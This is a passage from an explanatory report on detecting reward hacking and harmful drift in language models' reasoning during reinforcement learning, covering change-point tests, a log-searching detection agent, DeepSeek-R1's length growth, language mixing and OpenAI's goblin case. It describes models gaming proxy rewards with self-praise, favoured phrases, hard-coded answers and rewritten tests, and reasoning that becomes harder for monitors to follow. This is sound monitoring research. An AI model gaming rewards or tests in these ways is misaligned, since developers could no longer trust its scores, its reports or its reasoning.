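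The classical CUSUM also assumes a known distribution before and after the change. Shin and colleagues instead use bets that require only a limit on the average before the change, so the data can vary in other ways. They illustrate this with the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team, whose margin of victory or defeat varied too much between games and seasons to fit a simple distribution. They tested for a rise in the average margin from −1 or lower to above +1, with false alarms at least 1,000 games apart on average. The alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after star player LeBron James had returned to the team.

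The same approach works with tests that compare whole distributions. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) combines the MMD with a running total. According to the survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), methods like those of Shin and colleagues appear to be the first with a proven average run length for many problems where the form of the distribution is unknown.

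### How much change is too much?

All these tests would quickly raise an alarm in a normal training run if they looked for any change at all. Such an alarm wouldn't help developers, who already know that training changes the model. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model at a low learning rate and compared it with the original on a task of continuing Wikipedia paragraphs. After only 42 training steps, their test detected the change more than half the time, even when the fine-tuning data was code, which is unrelated to the task.

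A more useful null hypothesis is that the model has changed by less than a set tolerance. In the phrase example, the developer could accept any rate up to 3% and bet against the claim that the rate is within that limit. The multipliers become 0.05/0.03 ≈ 1.67 when the phrase appears and 0.95/0.97 ≈ 0.979 when it doesn't. If the true rate is 5%, the stake takes about 520 rationales to reach 20, compared with 184 when the limit was 2%.

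In Richter and colleagues' test, the tolerance ε reduces the stake a little with every pair of responses. With ε = 0.0038, 1,000 pairs divide the stake by about 45, so the models must differ enough to outweigh this loss. The researchers chose that value by measuring how much the original model's toxicity scores changed under different sampling settings. Five versions of the model, each fine-tuned on tasks unrelated to toxicity, still exceeded this tolerance. As the researchers raised the tolerance, the test stopped detecting the models that had changed least.

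For a translation task, they set the tolerance to the difference made by adding worked examples to the prompt. They then compared the original model with a specialised multilingual one, whose average translation quality score was much higher (0.30 compared with 0.17). The test nearly always raised an alarm within 100 samples, correctly detecting a change that was an improvement. The distance between two distributions doesn't show which is better, so a tolerance on distance can reduce the number of alarms without making them more likely to indicate harm.

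Another option is to set the tolerance on errors instead of text. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) tests whether a model's error rate has risen by more than a tolerance and treats any other shift as benign. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) extends the idea to cases where no one has checked the model's answers, and *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) presents a method with the same aim. These methods monitor models after deployment. During reinforcement learning, the equivalent would be to calculate the gold reward for a sample of rollouts.

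The two later methods track the average error since monitoring began, so they can be slow to detect a change. Suppose the error rate is 10% for 100 steps and then jumps to 40%, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The average doesn't exceed 15% until more than 20 steps after the jump, even with perfect measurements. A CUSUM on the error rate would avoid this delay.

Every tolerance also applies only to what the developer measures. Richter and colleagues note that their test needs a way to score the behaviour and isn't designed to find highly isolated changes, such as a backdoor that appears only with a particular trigger. An exploit that works on one type of coding problem could go unnoticed if the fixed set has few problems of that type.

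### Finding the start of hacking in a training log

When no one knows which feature to track, a language model can look for one. Wang and colleagues tested this in CHERRL, where they had planted a bias in each run and knew roughly when the model began exploiting it. Their Reward Hacking Detection Agent (RHDA) receives the scoring criteria and each rollout's step, prompt, answer and proxy reward, but not the clean reward or the name of the planted bias.

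The agent compares answers from early and late in training and looks for a suspicious difference. It then counts how often that difference appears at several steps in between, and searches the period of fastest growth more closely until it can identify the step where the change began. It can also write its own analysis programs.

The researchers compared the agent with simpler monitors that judged each step separately. The table shows results for the best version of the agent and for a monitor that read the model's reasoning and answers but not the scores.

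| Run | Onset range | Agent | Separate steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478–492 | 482 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, favoured words | 115–161 | 132 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301–443 | 383 | 283 |
| HealthBench, favoured words | 91–95 | 86 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, tone | 68–79 | 75 | No alarm |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460–466 | 454 | No alarm |

The agent's estimates fell within the range in four of the six runs and were five and six steps too early in the other two, for a total error of 11 steps. The format run's wide range lowers this total, since the agent's estimate of step 383 counts as correct there even though the main estimate of the onset is step 301. Measured against the main estimates, the total error is 120 steps, 82 of them from the format run.

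The separate-step monitor missed three of the six runs, and so did a version that could also see the scores. A closing phrase such as "feel free to ask" looks harmless in a single answer and becomes suspicious only when it appears in more and more answers. But the monitors also read much less than the agent, which used about 16 times as many tokens per run. They saw three examples at each of 16 steps, and a feature in 20% of responses has only about a 49% chance of appearing in three examples. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of comparing steps from the benefit of reading more.

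A fairer comparison is with Claude Code, a general coding agent, which had the same logs and could also write programs. It used the same underlying model as the best RHDA version, and its estimates missed the onset ranges by a total of 80 steps. RHDA's specialised search procedure and tools therefore seem to have helped, although six runs are a small sample.

The agent dated shifts more reliably than it explained them. It attributed the favoured words on HealthBench mainly to answers getting longer, though it cited the right phrase as evidence. A version built on a different model dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within a step but described it as a formatting template. A developer would need to check the examples before changing the reward.

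These results don't show that the agent could give an early warning. It worked on logs of finished runs, so only after training was over did it estimate when hacking had begun. Its search also starts from late answers, in which the exploit is already common and easy to see, and those answers wouldn't exist yet around step 90 of a live run.

An exploratory version of the agent, using another model, correctly recognised the hack in the VerInstruct run with favoured words. But it dated the hack to step 631, more than 500 steps too late, because it looked mainly at the first and last checkpoints.

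The agent might work as a live monitor if it searched the log repeatedly as it grew, but each search would add another chance of a false alarm. The false-alarm rate is unknown even for a single search, because all six test runs contained hacking. Testing the agent on CHERRL's two runs without hacking would have been a useful start.

The agent may be more practical for finding out what to count. If it identifies a phrase in one finished run, a developer who trains another model with the same judge can track that phrase from the first step with a CUSUM. The agent's logs included the models' answers but not their reasoning, so the developer would still have to check whether any pattern in the reasoning changes before the answers do. The new model could also learn a different exploit that neither the phrase nor the pattern would reveal.

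## How can harmless drift be told from degradation?

A detector can show that a model's rationales have changed, and roughly when, but the developer still has to decide whether the change is a problem. Training reinforces whatever earns the proxy reward, so a better method and a new exploit can spread at the same speed, lower entropy by the same amount and introduce similar new phrases. They differ in their effect on the task, and measuring that effect requires information from outside the rationales.

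### Common changes and their possible causes

The table lists five changes a developer might see and gives, for each, a benign cause, a harmful cause and a test that helps to tell them apart. Both causes can operate in the same run.

| Change | Benign cause | Harmful cause | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling entropy | The model settles on methods that work | It loses methods it still needs, or one exploit takes over | pass@k on hard problems, with trusted answers |
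| Longer reasoning | The model checks more of its work | Padding earns a higher score, or wrong answers get longer | Length of right and wrong answers to the same problem |
| Shorter reasoning | The model takes fewer detours | Generic templates replace reasoning, or a loophole makes the work unnecessary | Accuracy on new problems with the loophole closed |
| New vocabulary | The words name useful steps, or are only a habit | A judge favours the words, or they describe an exploit | Proxy and gold reward with and without the words, on the same problem |
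| Mixed languages | Some steps are easier to express in another language | The model is stuck, or a monitor can no longer follow the text | Accuracy when the model has to use one language, and a separate test of the monitor |

Entropy that stays steady isn't proof of healthy training, because it can hide template collapse, as Wang and colleagues found in *RAGEN-2*.

To find out why a model is writing shorter reasoning, researchers can test it on problems with the possible loophole removed. Its accuracy should hold up if it has become more efficient, but drop if the loophole was supplying the answers.

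### DeepSeek-R1's growing length

DeepSeek's R1-Zero is the best-known example of a model whose reasoning changed during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek trained it by applying GRPO directly to a pretrained model, with rewards only for correct answers and the required layout. During training, the model's average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses got steadily longer, and it used words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" five to seven times as often. DeepSeek interpreted this as the model learning to reflect on its work and explore alternatives.

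Accuracy rose so much that at least some of the extra reasoning was probably useful. But at about step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek also raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and response length and accuracy both jumped. Use of "wait" spiked at around the same time, after step 8,000, so the higher limit may account for some of what DeepSeek called an "aha moment". The counts of reflective words also need adjusting for response length. If responses became five times as long, a fivefold increase in these words would leave their rate per token unchanged.

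Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found another cause in GRPO itself. The algorithm divides each response's contribution to the update by the response's length. Suppose two wrong responses have an advantage of −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000. Each token counts for −0.01 in the short response and only −0.001 in the long one. Training therefore penalises each token less in a long wrong response, and the policy drifts toward long wrong responses. Among correct responses, the same division favours short ones.

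Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in two separate runs, one with ordinary GRPO and one with Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by response length or by the standard deviation of the rewards. In both runs, responses got longer as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept getting longer after the reward's rise had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this further growth. Dr. GRPO also made wrong answers on the test problems substantially shorter. Some of the growth in length that researchers had attributed to deeper reasoning was therefore a side effect of the optimiser.

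Liu and colleagues also questioned whether R1-Zero's reflection was new. They ran its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 500 mathematics problems and found that it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often, but reflection wasn't necessarily associated with higher accuracy.

A developer can look for this bias by tracking the lengths of right and wrong responses separately. Suppose half of a model's responses are right, and right and wrong responses both average 600 tokens. If the wrong ones grow to 1,400 tokens and the right ones stay the same, the overall average rises to 1,000, which could be mistaken for more careful thinking. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong responses tended to be longer than right ones in a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO. The developer should compare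 responses to the same problem, since hard problems produce both longer reasoning and more mistakes.

A flawed reward can also make responses longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a reward for chat quality that favoured length. With GRPO, the average response on a chat benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that adjusted rewards for length raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with an average response of 1,178 tokens, so most of the added text wasn't needed for a high score.

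DeepSeek also reported a clearer case of degradation. When it trained a model on a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model got worse at programming problems from the contest site Codeforces. DeepSeek therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final round of reinforcement learning. The programming scores exposed damage that the reward curve didn't show, even though programming ability is a poor measure of helpfulness.

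### Mixed languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a single rationale, which made the text harder to read. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a 7-billion-parameter model, language consistency gradually worsened without this reward and stayed stable with it. But suppressing the switching didn't improve the model's reasoning. With the reward, performance was about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding.

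*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) examined which training stage leads models to mix languages. Several related models were given Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems. The pretrained model switched languages on 14.8% of the problems, a version tuned to follow instructions on 8.8%, and QwQ-32B-Preview, which had gone through reinforcement learning with automatic checks, on 77.4%. Mixing increased during training in another model's saved checkpoints. Responses that switched languages did better than single-language responses to the same prompt, so GRPO reinforced them.

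The researchers then blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from writing English on the Chinese prompts, which lowered its accuracy by 5.6 percentage points. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the behaviour and measured the result. However, some of the loss could come from blocking English technical terms that the model may not know in Chinese.

On fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, the same restriction raised accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on these questions but switches to English out of habit. Other results also vary. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) cites a finding that responses without mixing were more accurate on logic problems, while *x1* (2026) found slightly larger gains where mixing increased than where it decreased. Whether a rise in mixing is harmful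 can therefore depend on the problems being solved.

Li and colleagues also noticed that the model sometimes switched languages completely when it was stuck on a hard problem, and often failed anyway. If a developer compared all responses that switch languages with all those that don't, these hard problems would make switching look harmful even if it had no effect.

### Harmless to the score or to the reader

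A change that doesn't hurt a model's performance can still make its reasoning harder to read. A model that solves more problems by switching languages has improved as measured by its gold reward, but a reader who knows only English can't follow part of its rationale. A developer who relies on reading rationales to catch reward hacking needs to track both gold reward and readability.

Reasoning can also get worse while the reward is unaffected. *RightDiff* (2026) trained models to judge which of two responses was better. One was rewarded only for picking the right winner, while the other was also rewarded for identifying the right differences between the responses in its rationale. Over 200 training steps, both reached similar rewards for picking winners, but the first model's rationales scored steadily lower on identifying the differences. The paper concludes that this model was guessing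 from surface cues, and calls this "rationale drift". *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that a badly specified reward can make reasoning harder to monitor. But Xiong and colleagues showed that training can also make reasoning easier to monitor, depending on the data.

Unreadable text can have causes other than training. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words in their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The researcher's possible explanations included unstable reinforcement learning that had left a meaningless defect, and training that had reinforced text which played no part in the reasoning. But the researcher thought it likely that reinforcement learning produces illegible reasoning that is meaningful, though perhaps not much more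 effective than legible reasoning.

*r1 cot illegibility revisited* repeated the R1 experiment with a different company hosting the model. Both versions answered the same 100 science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how hard the reasoning was to read.

| | Original host | Second host |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Responses scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
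| Wrong answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

R1's reasoning was more readable and its answers were more accurate on the second host, so the first host had probably set the model up badly. The original researcher found this convincing and agreed that the paper's evidence didn't support some of its claims. The rerun doesn't show that R1's reasoning is always easy to follow, and it didn't test R1-Zero or QwQ. But a developer who had compared R1 on the first host with an earlier model on the second would have seen a large drop in legibility that training didn't cause.

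### OpenAI's goblins

A harmless change can still be a sign of a fault in the reward. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explained why the company's models had started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No evaluation score had dropped and no training metric had spiked.

OpenAI first noticed the pattern in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so staff looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI didn't find the cause until after it had released GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures became even more common.

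The second investigation found that most of the mentions came from "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. It produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's instructions to use playful language explained some of the difference, but not why the habit kept growing from one model to the next.

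OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't, and to check how each reward had scored them. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to give higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined.

Goblins also appeared without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI tracked mentions of them during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and they rose by nearly the same proportion in each case. The reward applied only with the instructions, so the habit had transferred. OpenAI believes that a feedback loop then strengthened it, because staff reused some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with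 raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 had, although it never offered the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to mention them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of animals and creatures in general unless they are clearly relevant.

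The words did little harm, but they appeared because a reward for one style was changing the model's behaviour where nobody had asked for that style. The same fault could have spread something worse, such as flattery or false confidence. A developer who dismissed every harmless-looking phrase would miss faults like this, and only banning the word would leave the reward in place.

The case is weaker evidence about written reasoning, because OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT come from answers and its account of the training outputs doesn't treat reasoning separately. OpenAI also found the problem through complaints and a researcher's hunch, months before it knew the cause, so the case can't show whether the reasoning changed first.

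### Checking against a gold reward

The most direct way to test a shift is to compare the gold reward on samples of rollouts with and without the new pattern. The gold reward could come from a complete set of hidden tests for code, or from careful human grading for open-ended writing. A few hundred rollouts may be enough, since the developer is checking one suspected pattern rather than the whole run.

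A supposed gold reward can be misleading if the model has already seen the problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews a well-known case in which training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, which suggests that many were in its training data. A Llama model could do so for only 3.8%. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, a newer test.

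*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that such training makes the model retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation with newly generated arithmetic problems. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made performance collapse. The debate isn't settled, because other studies found gains on models outside the Qwen family. Under either explanation, a gold check needs problems the model can't have seen.

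*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) points out that checking the final answer, even on new problems, doesn't show whether the model derived the answer or guessed it and then verified the guess. If the developer cares how the model reached the answer, a person or a second model also has to read some of the rationales.

### Unchanged prompts and control runs

Testing on a fixed set of prompts rules out a change in the mix of problems as the cause of a shift, but it can't explain a change the model has learned. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that training on harder problems pushes GRPO toward longer responses, because more of the rollouts are wrong and the length bias described above takes effect. The model would then write longer responses to the fixed prompts as well.

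A control run can separate these causes. The developer trains a second copy of the model from the same starting point, with the same prompts and settings except for one change. Liu and colleagues changed the optimiser, but to investigate reward hacking, the developer would change the reward or remove the exploit. A clean reward may be too expensive for a full training run, but the developer may be able to afford it for a short run that starts from a checkpoint just before the shift.

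Wu and Tang included such a control, a model trained on the same sort of programming problems but unable to rewrite the tests. They compared the two runs using a direction in the model's activations that they associated with taking shortcuts. They first checked that the direction itself hadn't moved, since that could also have produced a difference between the runs. The versions extracted from the control and from the model that could hack both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the original, where 1 means that two directions are identical.

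Random rewards are another useful control because they carry no information about the task. *Exploration vs Exploitation* found that under random rewards, clipped updates mainly change the policy's entropy. If entropy falls as fast with random rewards as with the real ones, the fall isn't evidence of learning or hacking. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that rewarding correct answers leads Qwen models to use less code in their mathematical reasoning, while random rewards and rewards for layout have no significant effect. That change therefore seems to depend on what is rewarded.

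If a shift appears with the proxy reward but not with a clean or random one, the proxy is probably rewarding something the developer didn't want. If it also appears with the clean reward, it is probably part of learning the task. The random control needs some caution because random rewards can also change what a model does well. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random-reward training depended on the model's starting abilities and the information in the prompt.

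One control run often isn't enough. Deng and colleagues found that the step at which hacking takes over varies widely between repeated runs, so a control that looks clean at step 150 may only reach that point later. Running several random seeds for each condition gives a fairer comparison, but it means that, of the tests described here, control runs take the most compute.

### Comparing rollouts to the same prompt

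Another comparison takes less compute because it uses rollouts that GRPO has already produced. Each prompt has a group of rollouts, and some will contain the new feature while others won't. The developer compares the two kinds within each prompt, then averages the differences across prompts.

Pooling all the prompts can give a badly wrong answer. Suppose the word "wait" has no effect on success, but the model uses it in 80% of rollouts on a hard problem and 20% on an easy one. The model solves the hard problem 30% of the time and the easy one 90% of the time. With equal numbers of rollouts for each, those containing "wait" succeed 42% of the time and the others 78%, so the word looks very harmful.

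OpenAI made this kind of comparison between outputs with and without goblins, but measured only the proxy reward. Measuring the gold reward as well makes the result more useful. The table gives three invented examples.

| Feature | Proxy with it | Proxy without it | Gold with it | Gold without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible exploit | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Useful method | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
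| Harmless habit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first row, rollouts with the feature earn 0.5 more proxy reward and 0.1 less gold reward, so training will spread the feature even though it doesn't help. The second row has the same proxy rewards, so the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart without checking the gold reward. In the third row, rollouts with the feature earn no more of either reward, and the feature may have spread by chance or along with something else.

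The sample has to be large enough to support the conclusion. If both rewards are 0 or 1 and the developer checks 100 rollouts of each kind, the difference of 0.5 in proxy reward is nearly nine standard errors. The difference of −0.1 in gold reward is only about 1.5 standard errors, with a 95% range from roughly −0.23 to +0.03. The developer could conclude that the feature does not improve results nearly as much as the proxy reward implies, but could not conclude that it makes them worse.

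The comparison shows only a correlation, since the feature might accompany the real cause. A model might write "the tests only check" just before it hard-codes an answer, and the hard-coding would earn the reward. To test whether the feature itself affects the reward when a judge model sets it, the developer can delete the feature from a response and have the judge score it again. When the reward depends on a final answer, the developer can block the phrase and let the model continue, as Li and colleagues did with languages. The comparison also stops working once every rollout has the feature, so the developer should use logs from when it was still spreading.

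### How often is an alarm right?

The developer also has to consider how rare the problem is. Suppose a run of 400 steps is divided into 20 windows, and hacking begins in one of them, or 5%. A detector raises an alarm in 90% of windows that contain an onset and in 10% of windows that don't. In 1,000 such windows, 50 contain an onset and 950 don't:

- The detector raises 45 correct alarms (90% of 50).
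- It raises 95 false alarms (10% of 950).

Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or 32%, would therefore be correct, even though the detector sounds very accurate.

A second, independent test can help a lot. A test's likelihood ratio is how many times more often it comes out positive when there is an onset than when there isn't. The detector's ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9, so a positive result multiplies the odds of an onset by 9, from 1:19 to 9:19, which is the 32% above. If the second test also has a ratio of 9 and comes out positive, the odds rise to 81:19, or 81%. If it comes out negative, and it also misses 10% of onsets, the odds return to 1:19.

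The second test has to be independent of the detector, meaning it doesn't tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose it also gives a positive result in half of the windows where the detector raised a false alarm, instead of 10%. Its likelihood ratio is then 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and the probability rises only from 32% to 46%. Two statistics of the same text will often raise the same false alarms. Jin and colleagues found that entropy and n-gram diversity moved closely together, so a fall in one adds little evidence to a fall in the other. A gold check is more likely to be independent because it doesn't depend on the wording.

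These probabilities also depend on how often onsets occur. If only 1% of windows contain an onset, an alarm has an 8% chance of being correct, and a second positive test raises that to 45%. Developers can estimate a detector's sensitivity by planting exploits, and its false-alarm rate from runs with the exploits removed, but in a new environment most developers would have to guess how often unknown exploits appear.

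### What to check after an alarm

The cheapest checks should come first, except that the developer should save the current checkpoint and logs straight away. If the suspected exploit could do damage outside the training environment, it is safer to pause the run as well. A reasonable order is:

1. **Settings.** Look for changes to the maximum length, temperature, prompts, scoring code or hosting software around the time of the shift. R1-Zero's jump at step 8,200 and the unreadable R1 text would both have called for this check.
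2. **Fixed prompts.** Run an old and a new checkpoint on the same problems with the same software. If the shift disappears, the mix of training problems probably caused it.
3. **Examples.** Read rollouts with and without the new pattern, from the same prompts. This can reveal an obvious exploit within minutes, and it helps to define the feature for the later checks.
4. **Proxy reward within each prompt.** The logs already contain this information. If the feature earns no extra reward, it is less likely to be an exploit, though it could still make the rationales harder to read.
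5. **Gold reward within each prompt.** Check a sample of both kinds of rollout, on problems the model can't have seen. If the proxy reward rises with the feature and the gold reward doesn't, stop training on that reward and repair it.
6. **Readability.** Even if the gold reward is fine, test whether a monitor can still recognise a fixed set of known hacks from the rationales.
7. **Control runs.** Use these when the earlier checks disagree, or when a repair would be expensive enough to justify the cost.

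If the reward is at fault, the developer should also find out where the run's outputs were used. Supervised fine-tuning on those outputs can pass a habit to a model that never trained on the faulty reward, as may have happened with GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins.
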